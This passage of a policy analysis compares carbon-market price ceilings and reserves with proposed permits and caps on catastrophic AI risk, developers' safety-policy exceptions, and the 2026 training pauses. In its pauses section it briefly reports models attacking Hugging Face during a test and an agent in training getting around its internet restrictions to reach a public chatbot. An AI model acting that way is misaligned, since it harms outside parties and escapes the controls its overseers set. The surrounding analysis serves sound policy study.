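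Linkage does not increase the sum of the three caps, but it can raise emissions for some years if Washington's firms use surplus allowances that would otherwise have stayed banked. Jones cites modelling by Resources for the Future as evidence that linkage would allow deeper cuts across the region. Whether it does will depend partly on how governments set later budgets and how much of the surplus they remove.

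### New Zealand's reserve and its moving trigger

New Zealand releases its reserve inside ordinary auctions, as RGGI does. In 2021 the government offered 4.75 million units, each covering one ton, at each quarterly auction. If bidding reached the trigger price of NZ$50, the government could add up to 7 million more over the year, according to the law firm Anderson Lloyd's *Emissions Trading Scheme*. The reserve equaled more than a third of the year's ordinary auction supply, a much larger share than RGGI's was then.

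Bidders first reached the trigger price on 1 September 2021, when the auction cleared at NZ$53.85, as Carbon News' *NZU price crashes through CCR* (2021) reported. A price above the trigger means that the whole reserve sold, so bidders bought 7 million reserve units in a single auction, on top of the ordinary 4.75 million.

Nine days earlier, the government had announced that the trigger would rise in January (Carbon Pulse, *New Zealand to raise ETS price ceiling*, 2021). It set the 2022 trigger at NZ$70 instead of the planned NZ$51 (Ministry for the Environment, *Release of updates to NZ ETS regulations and SGG levy*). Anyone who believed prices would follow had good reason to buy before the end of the year. Stocking's conditions for a run on a reserve were largely met, because the stock was limited, buyers could bank the units, and the government had just indicated it would tolerate a much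 higher price.

Buying allowances in September would have been profitable, because the first auction of 2022 cleared at NZ$70 on 16 March, 30% above the September price. This doesn't prove that speculation emptied the reserve, since firms covering their own emissions had the same reason to buy early and the price might have reached the old trigger anyway. But a government that announces a higher trigger while the old one still applies gives people a reason to buy before the change.

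The March 2022 auction did not exhaust the reserve. The government offered 11.8 million units, including a new reserve of 7 million, and bidders bought 10.5 million for NZ$735 million, according to *Goldilocks carbon auction* (Llewellyn 2022). About 5.7 million of those came from the reserve, which left 1.3 million for the other auctions that year (calculated). As in RGGI, the price stayed at the trigger while there were units left to sell. Together the two releases put about 12.7 million reserve units into the market in less than seven months, two-thirds of what the government had planned to sell at its ordinary auctions in all of 2022.

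The government announced the higher trigger before the first release, so it wasn't reacting to that release. It sets limits on units and prices for five years at a time but has to review them every year (Ministry for the Environment, 2021). In the 2021 review it also raised the auction floor from NZ$20 to NZ$30 and lowered the 2025 cap from 31.1 million to 29.6 million, according to ICAP. It kept the reserve at 7 million. In *NZ ETS cost containment reserve trigger price set to rise materially*, the law firm Bell Gully calculated that the 2026 trigger would be double the level in the previous rules. Unlike Washington's changes, which loosened its market, these made New Zealand's stricter.

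### New Zealand's emissions budget

New Zealand's cap includes reserve units as well as auctioned and free ones, so selling the reserve doesn't exceed the cap. However, the government derives the cap from five-year budgets for national emissions. If reserve sales let firms emit more than a budget can accommodate, the government must find reductions elsewhere to meet the budget. It can also cut later supply, and ICAP notes that the government considers the stockpile of banked units when it sets limits on supply.

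Auction results record units and prices, but not emissions reductions made elsewhere. The 2021 and 2022 releases therefore show that a government will sell extra units, but not that it will make up for the extra emissions.

Forests affect the total more than the reserve does. Forest owners receive units for the carbon their trees absorb, and the cap does not limit these units. The government forecast 15 million of them for 2024, more than twice the annual reserve in 2021 and 2022. They count as offsets, O, in the accounting rule.

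### The EU's rule for sudden price rises

The EU's first carbon market covers power plants, heavy industry and some transport. Its Market Stability Reserve responds mainly to the number of unused allowances. The market had a surplus of 1.02 billion allowances in 2025, so the reserve will take in 190.5 million between September 2026 and August 2027, according to H2 Bulletin's *EU to Remove 190 Million Carbon Allowances from Market*.

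Article 29a of the EU's emissions trading directive also requires the reserve to release 75 million allowances if the average price over six months is more than 2.4 times the average of the preceding two years. If allowances had averaged €70 for two years, the next six-month average would have to exceed €168 to trigger a release.

This rule sets no fixed price limit. If the price climbed from €70 to €168 over ten years, it would not trigger a release of allowances, because the two-year average would rise too. The rule protects firms from a shock they had no time to prepare for, but not from a cap that becomes steadily more expensive. Officials also don't have to choose a trigger price that inflation or stricter targets would soon make outdated. The rule is so hard to trigger that it has not yet released any allowances.

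### A price limit loosened before the market opened

The EU's second carbon market, ETS2, will cover fuel for buildings, road transport and small industry. Because households will feel its price directly, governments worried about the cost and postponed the full start from 2027 to 2028. Early auctions are still due in 2027.

This market has a separate reserve of 600 million allowances and a price trigger of €45 a ton in 2020 prices, which is higher in today's money. Under the original rules, passing the trigger would release 20 million allowances. In June 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to double the release to 40 million and allow it twice a year, as Brussels Signal's *Council and Parliament strike deal on ETS2 market stability reserve* (2026) reported. This would raise the maximum annual release from 20 million to 80 million. The agreement was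 provisional and still needed formal adoption by both institutions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council reach provisional agreement on market stability reserve*.

According to S&P Global, the European Commission pointed out that 80 million is more than the 60 million by which the cap must fall each year. If the cap fell from 1,000 million one year to 940 million the next, a full release in the second year would raise supply to 1,020 million, allowing firms to emit more than the year before despite the lower cap.

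Even so, €45 is not a ceiling, because the rule limits how fast allowances are released. In the Commission's proposal, the larger releases run only until the end of 2029. Three years of full releases would total 240 million allowances, or 40% of the reserve (calculated). The price could therefore stay above €45 with more than half of the reserve unused.

The agreement also keeps reserve allowances valid after 2030. An expiry date would have worked like a cancellation, since any allowances still unused by then could never cover emissions. In April, Parliament had voted for an intermediate version that would keep unreleased allowances valid until the end of 2033, and some of them until 2035 (European Parliament, 2026). Extending their validity has no immediate effect, but more of the 600 million may eventually cover emissions.

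### How the price limits compare

| Price limit | Source of extra permits | Trigger | Quantity limit | Replacement duty | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington reserve | Budgets to 2030, then to 2040 | $65.26 in 2026 | 18.64 million, with 14.08 million more planned | None | Seven sales |
| Washington ceiling | New units | $80, once the reserve is empty | Firms' shortfalls | One ton per unit | Never |
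| New Zealand reserve | Units counted in the cap | NZ$50 in 2021, NZ$70 in 2022 | 7 million a year | Through the national emissions budget | At least twice |
| EU first market | Market Stability Reserve | Price 2.4 times its earlier average | 75 million per release | None | Never |
| EU second market | Separate reserve of 600 million | €45 in 2020 prices | 80 million a year, if adopted | None | Not yet open |

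Reserves can run out, as Washington's did over several sales and New Zealand's did in one auction. But a regulator with a limited reserve can state the maximum number of allowances in advance only if nobody refills the reserve, and Washington's legislature arranged to refill its reserve before it was empty. It took most of the added allowances from later budgets, so the long-run total is more secure than the total for any one period, provided future officials accept the smaller budgets they inherit.

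These markets add almost nothing to the American record on replacing emissions above the cap with equivalent reductions. The only explicit ton-for-ton duty in the table applies to units sold at Washington's price ceiling, and no firm has bought any. Keeping that duty costs the state nothing while prices stay below the ceiling, so Washington's decision to keep it is weak evidence that the state would pay for the reductions.

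Governments changed the price limits in all three places, sometimes before releasing any allowances. Washington sold its reserve at a lower price after the first sale and later lowered its ceiling, which it had never used. New Zealand raised its trigger just before the first release, and the EU quadrupled its maximum release before the market had opened. Washington and the EU made these changes because they were worried about costs, while New Zealand was tightening its market to meet its climate targets. A firm deciding whether to invest in cutting emissions can therefore treat the published trigger only as a forecast of what the government will do when the price reaches it.

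## Proposed AI permits and the exceptions in developers' safety policies

Nobody has set up a market in AI permits, so there are no auctions or reserve sales to examine. But several people have proposed permits or limits on risk, and AI developers have safety policies that restrict what they train and release. Some of these policies let a company relax its limits, usually in response to a competitor's actions rather than a high permit price.

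### Proposals for tradable permits

Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026) is the closest proposal to a market in risk permits. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, partly by how much computation they use, and cap the total computation available for those runs over a given period. Developers would need tradable permits for each unit of computation. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same run.

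Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits. A careful developer needs half a permit for each unit of computation, and a careless one needs two. For a run of 40 units, the careful developer needs 20 permits and the careless one needs 80. At $1 million a permit, the careless developer could save $60 million on permits by raising its safeguards to the careful developer's standard.

Total computation isn't fixed under this weighting. With those 100 permits, careful developers could use 200 units and careless ones only 50. The regulator is capping computation multiplied by estimated risk, so the cap limits risk only if the evaluators estimate that risk well. If they required half a permit per unit from a developer that should need a whole one, its permits would allow twice the intended risk.

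Christoph accepts that computation is not the same as harm and that developers might split their training runs to stay below the threshold. He doesn't mention a price ceiling or a reserve.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose limiting computation so that AI companies use less energy and smaller companies and academics can compete with large ones. Their cap covers only inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. They leave out training because they fear that capping it would harm research. They do not aim to prevent a catastrophe, though they think that less concentrated power over AI would also make it safer.

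Under their scheme, each company receives free allowances for electrical power according to the formula

A = O × B × C

where O is the company's output, measured in basic calculations (called FLOPs), B is a benchmark for the power needed per calculation, and C is an adjustment that the regulator can use to reward or penalise a company. Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of calculations, the benchmark is 0.9 and C is 1, so each receives 90 allowances. An efficient company that uses 0.8 units of power per calculation needs 80 and can sell 10. An inefficient one that uses 1.2 needs 120. It can buy the 10 spare allowances, but it has to save the other 20 by becoming more efficient or doing fewer calculations.

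If both companies later double their output and the benchmark stays the same, they receive twice as many allowances. The formula therefore limits power per calculation, and the regulator would have to set a separate cap on total power use. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall over time and reduce the number of calculations, but a company that halves its power per calculation when the benchmark halves can perform as many calculations as before.

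Their main result is a proof that companies use less computation when allowances have a price. In their model, a company chooses an amount of computation x to maximise

−x^(−k) − ax

The first term represents the model's errors, which shrink as the company uses more computation, at a rate set by k. The second term is the cost of computation, where a is the price per unit. Without allowances, the best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If each unit also requires an allowance worth b, the best choice is x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always smaller. For example, if k = 1 and a and b are both 0.01, computation falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

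The number of free allowances doesn't appear in this solution. It affects how many allowances the company buys or sells, but not how much computation it uses. Bornstein and Bedi also take the allowance price as given rather than deriving it from the size of the cap. They show that a price on computation reduces its use, which would also be true of a tax. They propose no price ceiling or reserve, but they would let companies bank allowances.

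They also describe a case that matters for any cap on computation. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek responded by finding ways to match leading models with much less computation. If companies react to a cap in the same way, each permitted unit of computation will produce a more capable system over time. A regulator that capped computation to limit risk would then have to keep lowering the cap just to hold the risk steady. (This is an inference from one case, and researchers improve efficiency without a cap too.)

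A participant in an online forum discussion suggested a much simpler scheme, in which the government would let companies train only, say, three AIs a year and auction the permits. The same person immediately objected that the auction would favour whoever expected to make the most money, when the public would want the permits to go to the developers least likely to cause a disaster.

Suppose one company expects to earn $20 billion from a new model that has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another expects to earn $10 billion from a model with a 1% chance. The riskier company could bid more and would win the permit. Christoph's weighting is one answer to this objection. If the riskier company needed five permits for every one the other needed, it could pay at most $4 billion for each, and the safer company would outbid it.

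The forum suggestion also had no price limit, so none of these three proposals includes a safety valve. However, Christoph's proposal and Bornstein and Bedi's would both penalise companies that exceed their permits, and neither specifies the size of the penalty. If a company could pay a fixed fine instead of obtaining a permit, no company would pay more than the fine for a permit, so the fine would act as a price ceiling. California avoids this by setting its penalty in allowances instead of money.

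### Limits that change with circumstances

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed capping the risk itself. Several outside assessors would have access to each company's systems and estimate the chance that its work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below a threshold, such as 1% a month. Companies could not trade their shares of the risk.

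The group chose 1% as an illustration, assuming three leading companies and a total risk of about 40%. If each company used its full allowance, the combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months, or 13 months with four companies (calculated). The threshold limits how fast each company adds risk, whereas a risk budget would fix the total over a stated period. The group calls 1% "enormously high". American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

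AI Futures would let the government relax this threshold if China accelerated its own AI development, but gives no maximum for the relaxed threshold. It estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so the government might not need the exception immediately.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, would move the limits in the opposite direction. He borrows from rules that require banks to hold more capital during a credit boom. Each AI model would receive a score equal to its training computation multiplied by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of computation, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 would score 10. If the developer connected it to three times as many other systems, it would score 30.

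Under Mehta's rule, when the total score for the leading developers rose quickly, they would have to test their models more, restrict what the models can access or deploy them more slowly. The rule would tighten safeguards when companies are racing hardest, whereas a carbon market's reserve loosens the limit when demand for emissions is strongest. But it would not cap the total score, and a public coordinator would make the final decision on how much to tighten the safeguards.

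### Exceptions that depend on competitors

No law requires the developers to follow such rules, but the largest have written policies of their own. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework that sets out the safeguards it requires once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 it added an exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to meet four conditions:

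- It would confirm that the risks had really changed.
- It would say publicly that it was making an adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

An internal group reviews reports on each model's capabilities and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, so the company itself would judge whether it had met these conditions. The third condition is the closest to a quantity limit, but it doesn't specify a number. Suppose a competitor's release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 3.1%. OpenAI might reasonably conclude that its own contribution was not meaningful. If five developers each reasoned this way, the chance would rise to 3.5%.

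Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the exception when OpenAI introduced it. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

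Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 that its safety levels "implicitly" required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains this commitment, as PC Gamer reported. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Earlier versions had already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones.

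Anthropic's main argument was that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. A second reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold, because that conclusion could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause.

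An announcement from two weeks before the new policy shows how this could happen. Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on that judgement alone. A developer facing a strict safety threshold has a reason to make its risks look low, much as Pizer worried that firms facing a strict carbon target would make their costs look high.

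Version 3.1, from April 2026, clarified that Anthropic would "remain free" to pause whenever it thought appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This gives the trust more influence over how Anthropic assesses risk, but the company still decides whether to pause.

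Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar condition. Its February 2025 version made the company's adoption of the protocols depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

All three exceptions depend on competitors, and each company decides when its exception applies. None sets a numerical limit on the extra risk or requires the company to reduce risk elsewhere in return. Anthropic publishes safety goals and risk reports, which help outsiders notice a relaxed limit but don't offset the extra risk.

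### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their models in 2026. OpenAI's first pauses came after its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. It was also preparing Astra, a model it thought might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both as signs of growing risk. The table also includes later decisions, reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns from large amounts of data.

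| Date | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra | Until the work met stricter security controls |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear |
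| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Six weeks |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | – |

On 1 December it was still unclear whether OpenAI's September pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that this pause had a real competitive cost and that they chose it without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards (Infobae, *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote of "costly delays". Both companies benefit from appearing responsible, so these statements are weak evidence of how large the costs are. A more concrete cost is the additional computing power, about 20%, that OpenAI's new monitoring system needs (Constantin,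 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

A training pause may also cost less than it seems, because the company can use the same computers to serve paying customers. In September, OpenAI was so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Any computers that the pause freed up would therefore have been useful elsewhere. The company could still fall behind a competitor, which is the concern that Altman and Brockman emphasised.

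OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop. Its models had attacked another company, and in September an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A company that continued after such incidents would risk more breaches and lawsuits. Not every pause led OpenAI to give up a model. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, but released it that month with stronger safeguards, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had announced.

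Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company will give something up voluntarily. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused it, and he announced it less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when investors were watching closely. Anthropic used the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its models against theft. Nine months earlier, it had dropped its promise to pause, so the delay also shows that a company may hold back when its policy doesn't require it to.

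But six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic chose the length. The company also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. AI Futures had suggested a legal minimum of about nine months for much the same purpose. Anthropic's willingness to wait two weeks is little evidence of whether it would wait nine months while a competitor did not.

The companies seem to doubt that acting alone is enough. In September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with competitors, though Siddiqui noted that agreement might be difficult. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for laws requiring risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators inside the companies and limits on the speed of development. He still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states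 might build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers could loosen these limits as confidence in safety techniques grows, which is a different trigger from a competitor's misconduct. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers' scores are hard to compare and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reports that outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. Enforcing a cap based on perplexity would therefore require a common way to measure it. Altman and Brockman did not propose a means of enforcement.

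Voluntary limits can also loosen without anyone invoking an exception. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the promise but thinks neither company has fully kept it, because protecting trade secrets makes such access expensive and inconvenient.

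## What a price ceiling would do to a cap on catastrophic AI risk

The exceptions in AI developers' policies don't state how much extra risk they allow or what it costs. Under a legal cap with a price ceiling, developers would at least pay a known price for each unit of extra risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to studying such a cap. Its economic model limits the monthly risk from AI development but has no tradable permits or permit price. Any prediction about the effect of a price ceiling is therefore an inference from carbon markets and the economics of catastrophes.

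### A ten-year risk budget

Suppose a law lets AI developers together impose a 0.1% chance each year, for ten years, of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the United States. The regulator issues 1,000 risk permits a year, each for a one-in-a-million chance. Independent assessors estimate the risk of each developer's work, and the developer must hold enough permits to cover it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a similar budget inside a single company, which can divide it among different capabilities. For example, a company that wants its models to write better code might allot more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks.

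Small risks roughly add up. An annual risk of 0.1% over ten years sums to 1.0%, but the exact figure is 0.996% because the catastrophe can happen only once. Adding different developers' risks also assumes that they don't overlap. If two companies relied on the same flawed safety method, their models might fail in the same circumstances, and the combined risk would be lower than the sum.

| Design | Permits over ten years | Total risk |
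|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Inside-cap reserve, all sold | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Outside-cap reserve a third as large as the cap, all sold | 13,333 | 1.3% |
| Price ceiling, with risk reaching 1% in one year | 19,000 | 1.9% |

Relative to the cap, the outside-cap reserve is about as large as RGGI's will be in 2027. The last row is only an example, since a price ceiling doesn't limit how many permits developers can buy. If they bought enough to reach 1% risk every year, the total risk would be 9.6%.

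A single year at 1% uses as much risk as the whole ten-year budget allows. If that year came first, the regulator could keep the ten-year total at 1.0% only by allowing no AI risk for the next nine years. California, by contrast, could make up for a moderate ceiling sale by trimming later budgets.

A cap of 0.1% a year is not especially strict. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that Britain's nuclear industry treats an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and that limit is a tenth of this cap.

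Many estimates of AI risk are nevertheless much higher than the cap. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though not necessarily for a ten-year period. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. Their definition of catastrophe was much broader and included any event that kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion.

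If estimates like these are roughly right, developers would from the first day need far more permits than the cap provides, and the price would go straight to the ceiling. The ceiling would then set the level of risk every year instead of only in emergencies.

A monthly limit like the one the AI Futures Project proposed would be a weaker guarantee than a ten-year budget. In Gan's example, the limit is about 4.9% a month for all companies together. If development took the permitted 30 months, the limit alone would guarantee only that total risk stayed below 77%. The risk in the simulations is far lower because companies are well below the limit most of the time.

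### The argument for a price

The expected harm from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Raising the probability from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore adds as much expected harm as raising it from 0.9% to 1.0%. Because marginal harm is flat, Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities favours a price.

Suppose each permit allows $5 billion of expected harm, and the regulator sells extra permits at that price. One developer can avoid a permit's worth of risk by delaying a model for a month, which costs $1 billion, so it waits. Another would have to give up a medical model worth $8 billion to avoid the same risk, so it buys the permit. Forcing the second developer to stay within the cap would cost $3 billion more than the harm it would prevent.

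A fixed limit can also cause long delays if safety research is difficult. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its models and doing safety research, and what it learns about safety lowers the risk of every later model. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which supposed that development at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be 57 times the limit, so the company has to halve that risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety.

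At the productivity Gan assumes for safety research, keeping to the monthly risk limit delays development by 12 months. The delay grows to 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Gan compares this with Weitzman's choice between prices and quantities, because a limit on risk leaves the delay uncertain, while rules that fix how companies use their computing power leave the risk uncertain. A price ceiling would let companies pay to exceed the limit instead of accepting a long delay, which would make the risk uncertain again.

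These figures are based on judgement, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. But they show why a government worried about China catching up might want an exception.

### What a permit would cost

American agencies use the value of a statistical life to price small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) uses $14.2 million for 2025.

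The United States has about 340 million people, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to 340 expected deaths. At $14.2 million per death, the harm is about $4.8 billion per permit, or $14.20 per person.

The price depends enormously on which catastrophe the permit covers:

| Catastrophe | Harm-based price of a one-in-a-million permit |
|---|---|
| $100 billion in losses | $100,000 |
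| One million deaths | $14.2 million |
| Death of everyone in the United States | $4.8 billion |
| Death of eight billion people, at the American value | $114 billion |

The law would therefore need separate permits for different kinds of catastrophe, or a rule for converting one kind of permit into another. Otherwise a developer could cover a risk of extinction with permits priced for the risk of a large financial loss.

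The value of a life is also debatable. Jones notes that the United States lost nearly 4% of its economic output by reducing activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. At today's incomes, that is about $1.13 per person for each one-in-a-million chance of death, or roughly $0.4 billion nationwide (calculated). This is less than a tenth of the official value, though Jones sees little reason to think the country spent the right amount. Counting future generations would raise the price instead.

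Few developers could afford many permits at $4.8 billion each. A company that expected to earn $20 billion from a model could pay for four, so it would go ahead only if the assessors put the risk at four in a million or less. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests a leading developer might pay about $10 million a year to insure against extreme AI accidents. That is about one five-hundredth of the price of a permit.

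With a ceiling this high, the 1.9% outcome in the first table could not happen, because the 9,000 extra permits would cost $43 trillion, about one and a half times the yearly output of the American economy (calculated). The ceiling would rarely be used unless the assessors thought the risks were tiny, so in practice the cap would be fixed.

A government would be under pressure to choose a lower price, partly because developers receive only some of the benefit of their models. If a medical AI prevented 1,000 deaths, the official value of those lives would be $14.2 billion, almost the price of three permits. But if the developer expected to earn only $2 billion, it would not buy even one. A subsidy for the medical benefits would solve this without lowering the permit price for everyone else, but a lower ceiling would be simpler and more companies would support it.

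Suppose the law let regulators consider affordability when setting the ceiling, as California's does for carbon, and they chose $10 million a permit. Developers could then buy the 9,000 extra permits for $90 billion, while the expected harm would still be $43 trillion. The economic argument supports a ceiling of $4.8 billion, not $10 million, but only the lower ceiling would give developers much relief.

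### Paying before a catastrophe

An oil company can pay for a spill after it happens, but a company whose AI killed everyone could not compensate anybody. Even a much smaller disaster could cost more than the company owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and it has little reason to worry about damages it could never pay.

A proposal in Lawfare would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay, which would also give them a reason to monitor each other. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters, so that courts could punish dangerous conduct before a disaster leaves no one alive to sue. Insurance would currently cover little of the cost of a catastrophe. AI Frontiers estimates that five developers each paying $10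 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of coverage, at most 0.5% of the damage from a $100 billion catastrophe.

Selling permits in advance avoids part of this problem, because a developer pays for the risk whether or not the catastrophe happens. The government could compensate people beforehand by sending every American $14.20 for each permit it sold. But nobody could refuse the payment and the risk that came with it, and people abroad or not yet born would receive nothing.

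The developer would have to hold its permits before it trained or used a model. Carbon markets can collect permits after firms emit and penalise those that hold too few, but no penalty would work after an extinction. For the same reason, the AI Futures Project wants assessors to estimate risks over a future period. Similarly, in Gan's model, a pause cannot repair a breach of the risk limit that happened before the pause began.

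Permits would therefore depend on forecasts, and experience would do little to correct those forecasts. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% if the true risk were 0.1% a year, and still 90% if it were 1% a year. A regulator that had issued far too many permits would probably see no catastrophe in ten years, just like one that had issued the right number.

### Harm without a clear upper limit

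Weitzman's 1974 comparison supports the argument for a price, but Weitzman (2009) raised a serious difficulty with pricing catastrophes. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* examines risks with "fat tails", where the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion and a 0.01% chance of losing $100 trillion. Each possibility adds $10 billion to the expected loss. If the pattern continues, the total depends on where the analyst stops counting. The analyst can't use past events to choose that point, because the worst ones are too rare for anyone to learn how often they happen.

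Weitzman's own argument also relies on extra income mattering more to people as they become poorer. In his model, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, he had to assume a finite value for the survival of civilisation, similar to the value of a statistical life but presumably very large. If that value is 1,000 times consumption, people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe, compared with about a third (calculated) if it is 100 times.

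The $4.8 billion permit price rests on an assumption of this kind, because it is calculated by counting the death of everyone in the country as 340 million separate deaths. This is ordinary practice. According to Jones, the economists Martin and Pindyck have also used the value of a statistical life to judge the gains from averting catastrophes. But people who would accept $14.20 for a one-in-a-million chance of death might not accept $1.42 million for a 10% chance, or might think that losing a whole society is worse than losing the same number of people separately. If either is true, the price is too low. If people object more strongly to each further increase in risk, marginal harm is also not flat.

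The economist William Nordhaus stresses that the dismal theorem holds only under certain conditions, including fat tails and strong risk aversion. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among possible disasters that might be as bad as catastrophic climate change. He was more worried about the climate, but admitted that this might be little more than intuition. He also asked whether his reasoning would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and said he did not know the full answer.

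The difficulty also affects a fixed cap. If the harm were infinite, no benefit could justify even one permit, and the right cap would be zero instead of 1,000 a year. Anyone who accepts a cap above zero has either put some limit on the harm or decided not to compare it with the benefits. Fat tails are therefore a strong reason to distrust any particular ceiling price, but they don't by themselves show that 0.1% is the right quantity.

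### When permits would be most expensive

Uncertainty about harm is a stronger reason to prefer a fixed cap if the harm tends to be greatest when permits are most expensive. Stavins thought economists had neglected this kind of correlation. It is quite likely with AI, because developers would want the most permits when a new generation of models was expected to bring large profits, and those models might also be the most dangerous. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the risk at full speed comes in the last three months, when the models are most capable.

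A dangerous model would need more permits, so the correlation would do no harm if assessors measured the risk correctly. But they might be least accurate about models unlike any they had seen. If they were right in ordinary years but estimated the risk in a boom at a third of its true level, the fixed cap of 0.1% would allow a true risk of 0.3% that year. If developers bought enough permits at the ceiling price to bring the estimated risk to 1%, the true risk would be 3%.

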